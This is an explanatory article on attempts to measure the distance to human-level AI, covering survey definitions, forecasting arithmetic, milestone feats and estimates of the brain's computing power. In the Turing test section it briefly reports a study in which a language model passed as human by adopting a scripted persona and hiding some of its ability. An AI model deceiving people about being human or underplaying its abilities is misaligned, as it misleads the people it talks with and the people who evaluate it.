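# How researchers have tried to measure the distance to human-level AI

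## What a measure of the remaining distance has to contain

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that does most cognitive work at least as well as people do. Researchers have argued since 1950 about how far off it is, and many have tried to settle the argument with a number. Some compared the speed of computers with estimates of the brain's. Others counted the arithmetic used to train an AI system, tracked scores on standard tests, timed the tasks a system can finish, or added up the paid work it could take over. Each of these quantities is a yardstick, a measurable stand-in for a distance nobody can measure directly. A yardstick also needs an endpoint, the value at which a forecaster expects human-level ability to appear.

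Measuring the distance to human-level AI assumes that machines and people can be placed on a single scale, which several researchers reject. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, offered the pocket calculator as a counterexample in Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* (2024), since it is far better than people at arithmetic and much worse at higher mathematics. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University told the same outlet that intelligence is "not a one-dimensional quantity", and that it would be silly to ask whether AI is smarter or dumber than any other point in a space with so many dimensions. Taken strictly, Cho's objection rules out every measure of the distance. Forecasters have mostly avoided the problem by dropping the word intelligence and naming an outcome instead, defined by a set of tasks, a set of jobs or a change in the economy. This makes the question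 answerable, but different forecasters have named different outcomes.

### What counts as arriving

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Müller and Bostrom reported a survey of AI experts from 2012 and 2013, with 170 replies to about 550 invitations. To avoid putting respondents off, they coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine able to do the work of most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". They thought "human-level intelligence" was elusive and likely to meet resistance, and that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) was already tied to a particular camp. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040. One expert replied that he or she had no idea what a typical human was, and Müller and Bostrom later questioned what "most" meant. It could mean most of the professions on a list, or the professions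 that most working people do. A machine that could drive, sell and clean might meet the second definition but fall far short of the first.

A decade later, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used the same term with a stricter definition. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 and defined HLMI as achieved when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". This definition changes "most" to "every" and "as well" to "better", and it adds cost. Respondents were asked to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Their combined forecast gave even odds of HLMI by 2047. Because the two surveys asked different questions, the difference between 2040 and 2047 does not show that experts pushed their forecast back by seven years.

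In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked 774 of the respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the date should be close to the one for HLMI, but it was 2116, about 70 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had shown gaps of more than 60 years. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The people who got the occupation question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and had named a job likely to be among the last to be automated, which may have made them more cautious. Some may have pictured actual adoption despite the instructions. Forecasts also varied when the definition stayed the same. Respondents asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while the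 answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34. These dates are weak evidence about when human-level AI will come, but rather good evidence that the wording of a target can move a forecast by decades.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition considers the economic value of work, whereas Müller and Bostrom counted professions. It adds a requirement of autonomy, drops the one about cost, and still leaves "most" undefined. In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the mission of making AGI benefit humanity without defining the term.

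The third kind of target is an effect on the world. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced "transformative AI" to guide the grants of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. The term roughly means AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition with several ways to qualify. AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do, at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition.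 The first two routes are tests of ability, so "transformative" is less purely economic than it sounds. Karnofsky meant the term to be looser than AGI or HLMI, so a system that beat people in a few important fields could count even if it lacked many ordinary human skills.

Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI is looser, but it still requires a change about as large as the one that followed the first industrial revolution. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, complained that most newcomers misread the definition, probably because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had accustomed them to something milder. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars.

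Forecasters can also agree on a definition and still be predicting the dates of different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates three moments: when a system with the ability first exists, when products and workplaces adopt it, and when productivity, jobs or security measurably change. Productivity gains across American manufacturing appeared two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, so the lag for AI may be much shorter. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

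### Four pieces and one division

Once the target is fixed, a forecast based on a measure needs a quantity to track, its present value, the value it must reach and its growth rate. Forecasts differ most in the quantity they use. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast used the amount of computation used to train a system, while the time horizon is based on how long people take to do the tasks a system can complete.

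Many of these quantities grow by multiplication, so forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A quantity that rises from one thousand to one million has gained three orders. If it grows by the same factor every year, it gains the same number of orders every year, and the forecast comes down to one division:

**years left = orders of magnitude left ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year**

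The wait in years is (log₁₀ E − log₁₀ Q) ÷ g, where Q is the present value, E is the endpoint and g is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year. For a quantity that grows by addition, such as a percentage score on a test, the wait is the number of points remaining divided by the points gained per year.

Suppose ten orders remain. At 0.5 orders a year, which is a little more than a tripling every year, the wait is 20 years. At 1.0 order a year it is 10. Now suppose the forecaster has put the endpoint in the wrong place by two orders, a factor of one hundred:

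| Orders actually left | Wait at 0.5 orders a year | Wait at 1.0 order a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 years | 8 years |
| 10 | 20 years | 10 years |
| 12 | 24 years | 12 years |

A hundredfold error in the endpoint moves the date by four years at the slower growth rate and by two at the faster one. Much of the appeal of fast-growing measures is that a forecaster can be very unsure of the endpoint and still give a fairly narrow range of dates. Errors in the growth rate matter more. With ten orders of magnitude to go, mistaking a rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year for 1.0 moves the date by a decade.

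As the gap closes, an error about the endpoint can come to matter more than an error about the rate. With one order of magnitude left, the same mistake about the rate adds only a year, making the wait two years instead of one. Setting the endpoint two orders too low still adds two or four years, which is now more than the whole predicted wait. If the endpoint is two orders too high, the ability should already be here.

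The endpoint has the least evidence behind it. Researchers can read the present value and the past growth rate from records, though they have to assume that the growth will continue. They have no record of the endpoint, because nobody can inspect a human-level machine before one exists. They have to argue for one, for example by claiming that a machine needs about as much computation as a brain, or that a system which matches people on a certain test will match them at work. Sarma and colleagues write that governments may like thresholds in training computation because inputs are comparatively easy to observe, but that the same input does not always yield the same ability. Quantities closer to the ability itself, such as the share of real jobs a system can do, need a less speculative argument but are much harder to measure.

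### When a growth rate means something

The division works only if a step in one part of the scale represents the same amount as a step in another. Suppose the water in a kettle warms from 50 to 60 degrees Celsius in a minute. With 40 degrees to go at 10 degrees a minute, it should boil in four minutes. In Fahrenheit, the water has warmed by 18 degrees to 140 and has 72 degrees to go, and 72 divided by 18 is also four. The forecasts agree because both are interval scales, on which equal steps mean equal amounts wherever the zero lies.

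A cook without a thermometer can tell only that the water is hotter than it was. The cook has an ordinal scale, which gives only an order. Any rising series of numbers records that order equally well, including the squares of the Celsius readings. Suppose the water warms from 50°C to 60°C in a minute and boils at 100°C. Extrapolating from the Celsius readings gives a wait of four more minutes. Their squares are 2,500, 3,600 and 10,000, which leaves 6,400 units at 1,100 a minute, or nearly six minutes. Cubes give more than eight minutes for the same water. A date extrapolated from an ordinal scale therefore depends on which numbers someone chose to represent the ranks.

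The distinction comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946). He proposed the same test, that a scale is not an interval scale if it serves its purpose just as well after its values are squared. He placed measures of intelligence among the ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones. He allowed averages and similar statistics on such scales because they often lead to useful results, but he urged caution about the conclusions. Stevens also described a stronger type, the ratio scale, which has a true zero, so that "twice as much" is meaningful. He considered logarithms proper only on ratio scales, and counting in orders of magnitude means taking logarithms, so by his standard it requires a ratio scale.

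*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) sorts AI measurements by type of scale. A leaderboard rank shows which model is better but not by how much. A capability score estimated by fitting a statistical model to many test results could in principle form an interval scale. Training time, energy use and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) are measured on ratio scales.

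Computation easily passes Stevens's test, but a steady increase in computation need not mean a steady increase in ability. Even where ability has a well-established score, the shape of progress can depend on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating for players. But Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct. General AI capability is harder to measure than chess ability, and Ord argues that it is unclear how to assign numbers to it even when the ranking is agreed.

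### Three questions for every yardstick

A measure of the remaining distance to human-level AI can track the wrong quantity, set the wrong endpoint for it, or misjudge how fast it is growing. Getting one of these right is little evidence that the others are right, so each needs its own question.

1. **Did the quantity follow its forecast?** This is the easiest to check, since it needs only the old prediction and the later record. It tests the growth rate. A forecaster can be exactly right about the price of computer chips in 2020 and have learned nothing about what the chips would be able to do.

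2. **Did the expected ability arrive when systems crossed the threshold?** This tests the endpoint, and with it the argument that ties the number to human-level ability. It needs a definition from before the event. A machine that does most valuable work better than people, but not every task, would satisfy OpenAI's charter if it were autonomous enough and would fall short of HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it, so a forecaster who left the target vague could claim success or deny it at will.

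3. **Did the yardstick keep working as systems neared its endpoint?** A measure can track progress well for years and then stop separating good systems from better ones, as an exam does when every candidate scores 98%. Developers may also have learned to raise the number without raising the ability behind it. Either way the reading is least reliable when the predicted date is closest.

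## Single feats as milestones, from the Turing test to expert lists

The oldest way to measure the distance to human-level AI is to list things that people can do and machines cannot. The measure has no units, because a machine has either performed a feat or it hasn't. The remaining distance is the set of feats still on the list, and forecasters predict when a machine will perform a particular one. The method works only if a machine that can perform a listed feat can probably do much else.

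### Turing's prediction

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing thought the answer to "Can machines think?" depended too much on how people use the words, so he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass as the person, and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. Random guessing would be right half the time, so a machine could meet this target by fooling interrogators in three games out of ten.

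The fifty years ended in 2000. The first solid evidence of a machine passing the three-party game came 25 years later, in Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each interrogator held two text conversations at once, one with another participant and one with a machine, for up to five minutes, and then said which one they thought was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

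The four machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Meta's LLaMa-3.1, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were tested with two sets of instructions. The plain version told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied recent news and details of the study. The longer version added the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who is interested in internet culture, doesn't know much about the world, uses some slang, and mostly replies in fewer than five words.

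| Machine | Interrogators chose the machine | Interrogators chose the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 21% | 79% |

The last column is the one to compare with Turing's 70%. GPT-4.5 met the target even without the persona. With the persona, interrogators did far worse than chance, because they judged the model to be the human more often than they chose the real person.

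The results at the bottom of the table are harder to reconcile with the idea that the game measures intelligence. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, did about as well as GPT-4o, a modern language model that can write code and essays. Among the Prolific workers, interrogators identified ELIZA as a machine only 73% of the time, leaving it within three points of Turing's target. The persona also doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without any change to the model. Jones and Bergen answer that a developer could train the persona in, so it doesn't matter whether the model or the prompt gets the credit. They add that simple tricks cannot fully explain the results, since the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game.

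That defence is fair, but it concerns a different ability from the one Turing had in mind. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the most reliable reasons for a correct verdict was that a witness did not know something an AI would know. By 2025, then, a machine had to hide some of its ability to pass. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness, not intelligence directly. They also suggest that longer games, expert interrogators or prizes for correct answers might give a different result.

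### Chess and Go

In the decade after Turing's forecast, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem in that time. The text appears in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020). Simon (1998) recalled in an email that they had announced the forecast at an operations research meeting in 1957 and published it the next year, and that it had nothing to do with the Turing test. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the forecast.

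Newell and Simon, with Cliff Shaw, wrote a chess program that was meant to imitate the play of human grandmasters. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, it needed more than an hour for each move. A victory by a program of that sort would have meant that someone had worked out a good part of how people think, but the programs that eventually beat the best human players relied on search instead.

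A search program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those. If every position offers 30 moves, looking two moves ahead for each side produces about 810,000 positions, and looking three moves ahead produces about 729 million. No computer can follow every line to the end of the game, because perfect play would mean examining some 10¹²⁰ games, more than there are atoms in the known universe. So the program stops at a certain depth, scores the resulting positions with a formula that counts things like the pieces each side has left, and works backwards, assuming both players choose their best moves. Programs can search deeper by skipping lines that cannot affect the choice or by running on faster computers.

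Chess has the fixed rules, full view of the board and clear definition of winning that this procedure needs, but most human work has none of them. *ComputerChess History*, written when Kasparov was still unbeaten, blamed the failed ten-year forecast on researchers badly underestimating human thought and the difficulty of modelling it. It still expected fast hardware and sophisticated software to win at chess, and they did, without solving the problem of modelling human thought.

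Programs took longer to master Go because it offers many more moves and has no simple way to score a position. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol. Its developers had trained neural networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions, and combined them with search. This kind of learning transfers to other problems much better than a hand-written scoring formula, though AlphaGo itself could only play Go. It had also practiced far more than any person could, playing perhaps a hundred million games against itself, compared with about 50,000 in Lee's life.

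### Asking the people who build it

That last comparison comes from a survey. A few months after AlphaGo's victory, researchers began asking people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences to predict when AI would achieve each of a list of feats, and when it would reach human level. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the first round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues followed. All three used the stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task.

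| Survey | Responses (response rate) | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the expected date for HLMI moved one year closer, while the date for full automation, which should be nearly the same event, moved 26 years further away. In the 2023 survey, the two dates moved closer by 13 and 48 years. That survey followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which probably explains why both dates moved closer, but the size of the change is harder to interpret because answers vary so much for other reasons. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America expected it in 74, a gap more than three times as large as the 13-year shift in 2023.

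The rounds also surveyed mostly different people, so changes between them are not evidence that many individuals changed their minds. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues went back to the 2016 respondents and matched the answers of 49 of them across three years. But they reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts warns against comparing much of their data directly with the other rounds.

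Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a smaller but more intensive effort, a standing panel of experts. By its third wave, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), members were spending a median of 44 minutes on each questionnaire, compared with about 12 for the 2016 survey. Wording was still a problem. The institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), pointed out that members had actually been asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030.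 The 23% is therefore a forecast of a vote, and would match the probability of rapid progress only by coincidence. A member who was certain of moderate progress, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid", would have answered 25%.

### How the milestone forecasts turned out

Forecasts of human-level AI cannot be scored until it arrives, but the shorter-term entries on the list can. The 2016 survey had 32 of them, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, and respondents gave 20 of the 32 at least even odds within ten years. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked the list in 2023 against the answers from both 2016 and 2022. A selection of his results:

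| Feat | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain a program's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
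| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2021–22 | 2027 | not by 2023 |

The 2016 panel looks impressive. By Alexander's count, it predicted six feats too early and six too late. However, its forecast for the essay looks exactly right partly because of the figures chosen. Grace and her co-authors asked each question in two versions and averaged the answers, and their published median for the essay was 9.6 years, or 2026.

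Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, also judged the forecasts favourably, using a formal score. He estimated that the experts had expected AI to achieve about nine of the 32 feats by early 2023, and judged that it had achieved ten. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.19. A perfect score is zero, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the feats, the score worsened to 0.31, so the experts had some idea of which feats were closer. They underestimated progress on text and code and overestimated it on games and robots.

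Levermore also found that question wording affected forecasts less consistently for single feats than for HLMI. Respondents who were asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-40 song said ten years, while those who were asked for the probability in ten years said 27.5%. But in a sample of ten feats, only five showed this pattern, while three showed no difference and two showed the opposite.

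The 2022 panel did much worse. Nine feats came earlier than it expected, and none came on time or later. Some had already happened before the survey. The program Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the panel predicted that feat for 2027. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, so Alexander also looked at feats achieved after the survey closed. ChatGPT came out about three months later, and his judges thought it achieved five more of the feats, which the panel had expected to take between four and ten years.

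Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for a problem that seems hard but tractable, and would choose the same number whenever they were asked. Panels with fixed dates in mind would have given the same dates in 2016 and 2022, while panels that always answered "six years from now" would have given dates six years later in 2022. The median feat's date moved three years later. If Alexander is right, the 2016 panel was partly lucky because its usual answers happened to fit the next few years, and the same habit made the 2022 panel look foolish.

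### What fraction of the way?

*AI Progress Estimate* describes how Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, tried to estimate the distance to human-level AI without asking experts for a date. He asked people with about twenty years in a field how much of the way to human-level ability the field had covered in that time. The most impressive demonstration he had seen at a 2012 conference was a system that wrote sentences about short videos, and judges found 26.7% of the sentences true. His own guess for his area was 5 to 10%, and several colleagues there agreed. Over the next five years he asked others. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie 20% for language processing, and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping.

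The calculation uses the same division as in the previous section, but for a quantity that grows linearly. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ *f* years, so 20 ÷ *f* − 20 years remain. At 10%, 180 years remain, and at 5%, 380 years remain. Hanson inferred that, if the pace didn't change, human-level ability was at least a hundred years away and possibly many hundreds. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculated a median of 372 years from 2020, based on the roughly 15 answers he collected.

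The 2016 survey included a similar question, and the same arithmetic gave 36 years. Experience explains part of the tenfold gap. Answers from respondents with under ten years in their field implied 24 years, while those from the eight with at least twenty implied 142. Newcomers may overestimate the progress they have seen, or most of the progress may have been recent, in which case a twenty-year average understates the current speed. The dates of the answers in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) support the second explanation. Everyone Hanson asked in 2012 reported no acceleration, but four of the answers he collected between 2014 and 2016 reported some.

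Besides steady speed, the method assumes that "5% of the way" means a definite amount, but the experts had no agreed scale for measuring it. Cardie's 20% for language, given in 2013, implies 80 more years. Henry Kautz's 10%, given in 2016, implies 180, although Kautz did see a noticeable acceleration in the previous five years. Within seven years of Kautz's answer, ChatGPT was writing acceptable history essays. That is well short of everything people do with language, but it is very hard to reconcile with a field that had 90% of the way left to go and was moving at its old pace.

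### Did the goalposts move?

Hanson asked people to judge each field as they had conceived it twenty years before, since anyone looking back can define a field by whatever has gone well. The usual complaint is the opposite, that people looking back discount what has gone well. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that whenever a machine acquires an ability once thought uniquely human, people downgrade that ability to something mechanical. People treated chess as a sign of thinking until Deep Blue won, and then gave it less weight. GPT-4.5 attracted little notice when it passed the Turing test. Béchard's friend, whose remark prompted the article, thinks most people in 1995 would have said that today's systems had humanlike intelligence or better.

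The reply is that these feats were always poor proxies for human-level AI, as became clear when AI systems achieved them. Tests of single abilities work reasonably well on people because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who passes the bar exam can usually also remember a client's instructions, notice a missing document and admit to not knowing. GPT-4's top-decile score on a simulated bar exam did not guarantee these other abilities, because a model can reach that score in a different way than a person does.

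One way to judge between the two sides is to check whether an objection was first made before or after a machine passed the test. Philosophers were arguing by 1964 that the Turing test might be too easy because human judges are fallible. That was six decades before a machine passed it, so people who raise the point now did not invent it to avoid conceding. The timing is less favorable for Go. Respondents to the 2016 survey, held just after AlphaGo's victory, estimated that it would take 17.6 years for a machine to beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. Nobody had set Deep Blue a similar limit. The limit does reflect a real difference between machines and people, but it was added after the machine had won.

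The surveys offer some evidence about which feats deserve weight, because they kept old entries on the list even after machines had achieved them. Pluribus, a program built for poker, won at the game in 2019, and by 2022 the forecast for human-level AI had barely moved. ChatGPT then achieved five of the feats at once without having been built for any of them, and the next forecast was 13 years earlier. Other systems also appeared that year, so the comparison is suggestive at best. It fits the view that one system doing many unrelated things is better evidence of the remaining distance than many systems doing one thing each. Later tests such as the ARC-AGI puzzles try to make a related demand by setting problems that a system should not have met before.

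## Comparing computer hardware with the brain

Forecasters can extrapolate computer speed, unlike a list of feats, because it has units and a century of records showing rapid growth. Starting in the 1970s, some researchers therefore measured the distance to human-level AI by comparing computers with the brain, which processes signals at some finite rate. They argued that if a computer works at least as fast as the brain, some program would let it do what the brain does. The forecaster then has to predict when a computer will reach the brain's rate and how much that computer will cost.

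Older estimates are in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Newer ones are in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where each operation is a single calculation on two numbers. An instruction and a FLOP are different amounts of work, but estimates of the brain's computing rate are so rough that the difference hardly matters.

### Scaling up the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made one of the best-known estimates in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its function was fairly well understood, and robot vision programs already did something similar.

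1. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point in an image.
2. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying the result for one patch of the image. Matching them takes 100 million instructions per image.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which makes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

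Moravec was estimating the computing power needed to run efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. His estimate allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one.

The fourth step assumes that the rest of the brain works like the retina, and scales up by volume. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, objected in the journal's *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that the retina is unusually specialised tissue, and that neuron count is a better basis for scaling than volume. By his count, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure was too low, but his count gives a smaller multiplier than Moravec's, which would make the figure 10 to 100 times too high. His separate estimate, based on signals passing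 between columns of cells in the cortex, was 10¹⁶. Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so volume is a better guide to computing power than neuron count.

Moravec also checked his figure against chess. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so matching Deep Blue would have taken about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Deep Blue played about as well as Garry Kasparov, so the two figures agree if Kasparov could apply the equivalent of a thirtieth of his brain's computing power to chess. Moravec found this fraction plausible, but nobody had measured it. A fraction of one three-thousandth would have supported a figure for the brain a hundred times higher.

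Moravec argued that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person, so humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Individual AI programs had about 500 MIPS of computing power in 1998, roughly 200,000 times less than he thought they would need. Closing that gap would take about 26 years if computing power doubled every 18 months, as it had in the 1980s, or under 18 years if it doubled every year, as it seemed to be doing in the late 1990s. Moravec expected suitable cheap machines in the 2020s.

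He had been making such forecasts for more than twenty years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled how the numbers had changed:

| Estimate | Brain's rate (operations per second) | Basis | Expected hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Switching operations in the brain | About ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled by neuron count | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
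| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled by volume | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

The crash programme never happened, but in his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec still thought that engineers could close the millionfold gap between computers and the brain in ten years and achieve human equivalence perhaps by the next decade. Between 1988 and 1998 he made his target a hundred times harder by requiring ten times the computing power at a tenth of the price. His predicted date barely moved because the cost of computing had begun to fall faster.

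### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used higher figures for the brain and expected faster growth. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (*Scientific American*, 2008), he put the brain at 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by around 2020. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he had estimated that imitating the function of every brain region would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that simulating the important behaviour of each neuron and connection would take 10¹⁹.

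The appendix contains a formula for S, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, based on the record of twentieth-century machines:

**log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11**

This curve is steeper than an ordinary exponential because the yearly gain increases, from about 0.25 orders of magnitude in 2000 to 0.33 in 2023, when S reaches 10¹⁶. Kurzweil calculated that, with growth this fast, underestimating the brain's processing power by a factor of a thousand would delay the result by only about eight years. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also drew on estimates of the brain's processing power to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

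### Four ways to estimate what is enough

The most thorough comparison is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), which estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do. Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. In a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he likened the estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to cross the river, though a better design might need fewer.

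Carlsmith gave most weight to modelling the brain's mechanisms. A cell contributes to a task through the signals it sends to other cells, so a model can leave out whatever does not affect those signals. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and he thought a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, modelling them would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought this range could plausibly cover learning too, and that other kinds of signalling, many of them slower or less precise, would not add much.

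The second method scales up from a part of the brain whose function a computer can already approximate, as Moravec did. With Moravec's figure for the retina, Carlsmith got 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain, depending on whether he scaled by neurons, volume, energy use or something else. But besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output use at least 10,000 times as much computation as Moravec allowed, which raises the range to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith also tried the visual cortex, starting from an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to label ten pictures a second. He had to guess how much of the cortex does comparable work and how far the classifier fell short of a person, and he called these guesses "very made-up".

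The third method uses Landauer's principle from physics, under which erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7×10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁹ if it multiplied numbers the way current chips do. Matching the brain could require more than this, because the brain may not work by anything like these operations, but several of the experts were confident that the true requirement is much lower.

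Finally, how fast the brain moves information might indicate how much it computes. AI Impacts had estimated this speed and multiplied it by the ratio of computation to communication in eight leading supercomputers. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, had made a looser comparison, which suggested that the brain's internal communication is no better than that of a single graphics chip. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate.

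| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Modelling mechanisms | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scaling from the retina (Moravec's figure) | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Scaling from the retina (neural networks) | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Scaling from the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ |
| Physical energy limit | No more than about 10¹⁹ to 7×10²¹ |
| Communication | 10¹⁴ or less (Christiano); 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ (AI Impacts) |

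Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. He is not a neuroscientist, and he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

### Why the estimates disagree

These figures differ by a factor of a billion or more, mainly because researchers disagree about how much of a neuron's activity a computer has to copy. Very little of the difference comes from the number of neurons, which most estimates put near 10¹¹. The firing rate also makes a large difference, as Kurzweil's neuron-level calculation used 100 transactions a second for each connection, at least a hundred times Carlsmith's rate.

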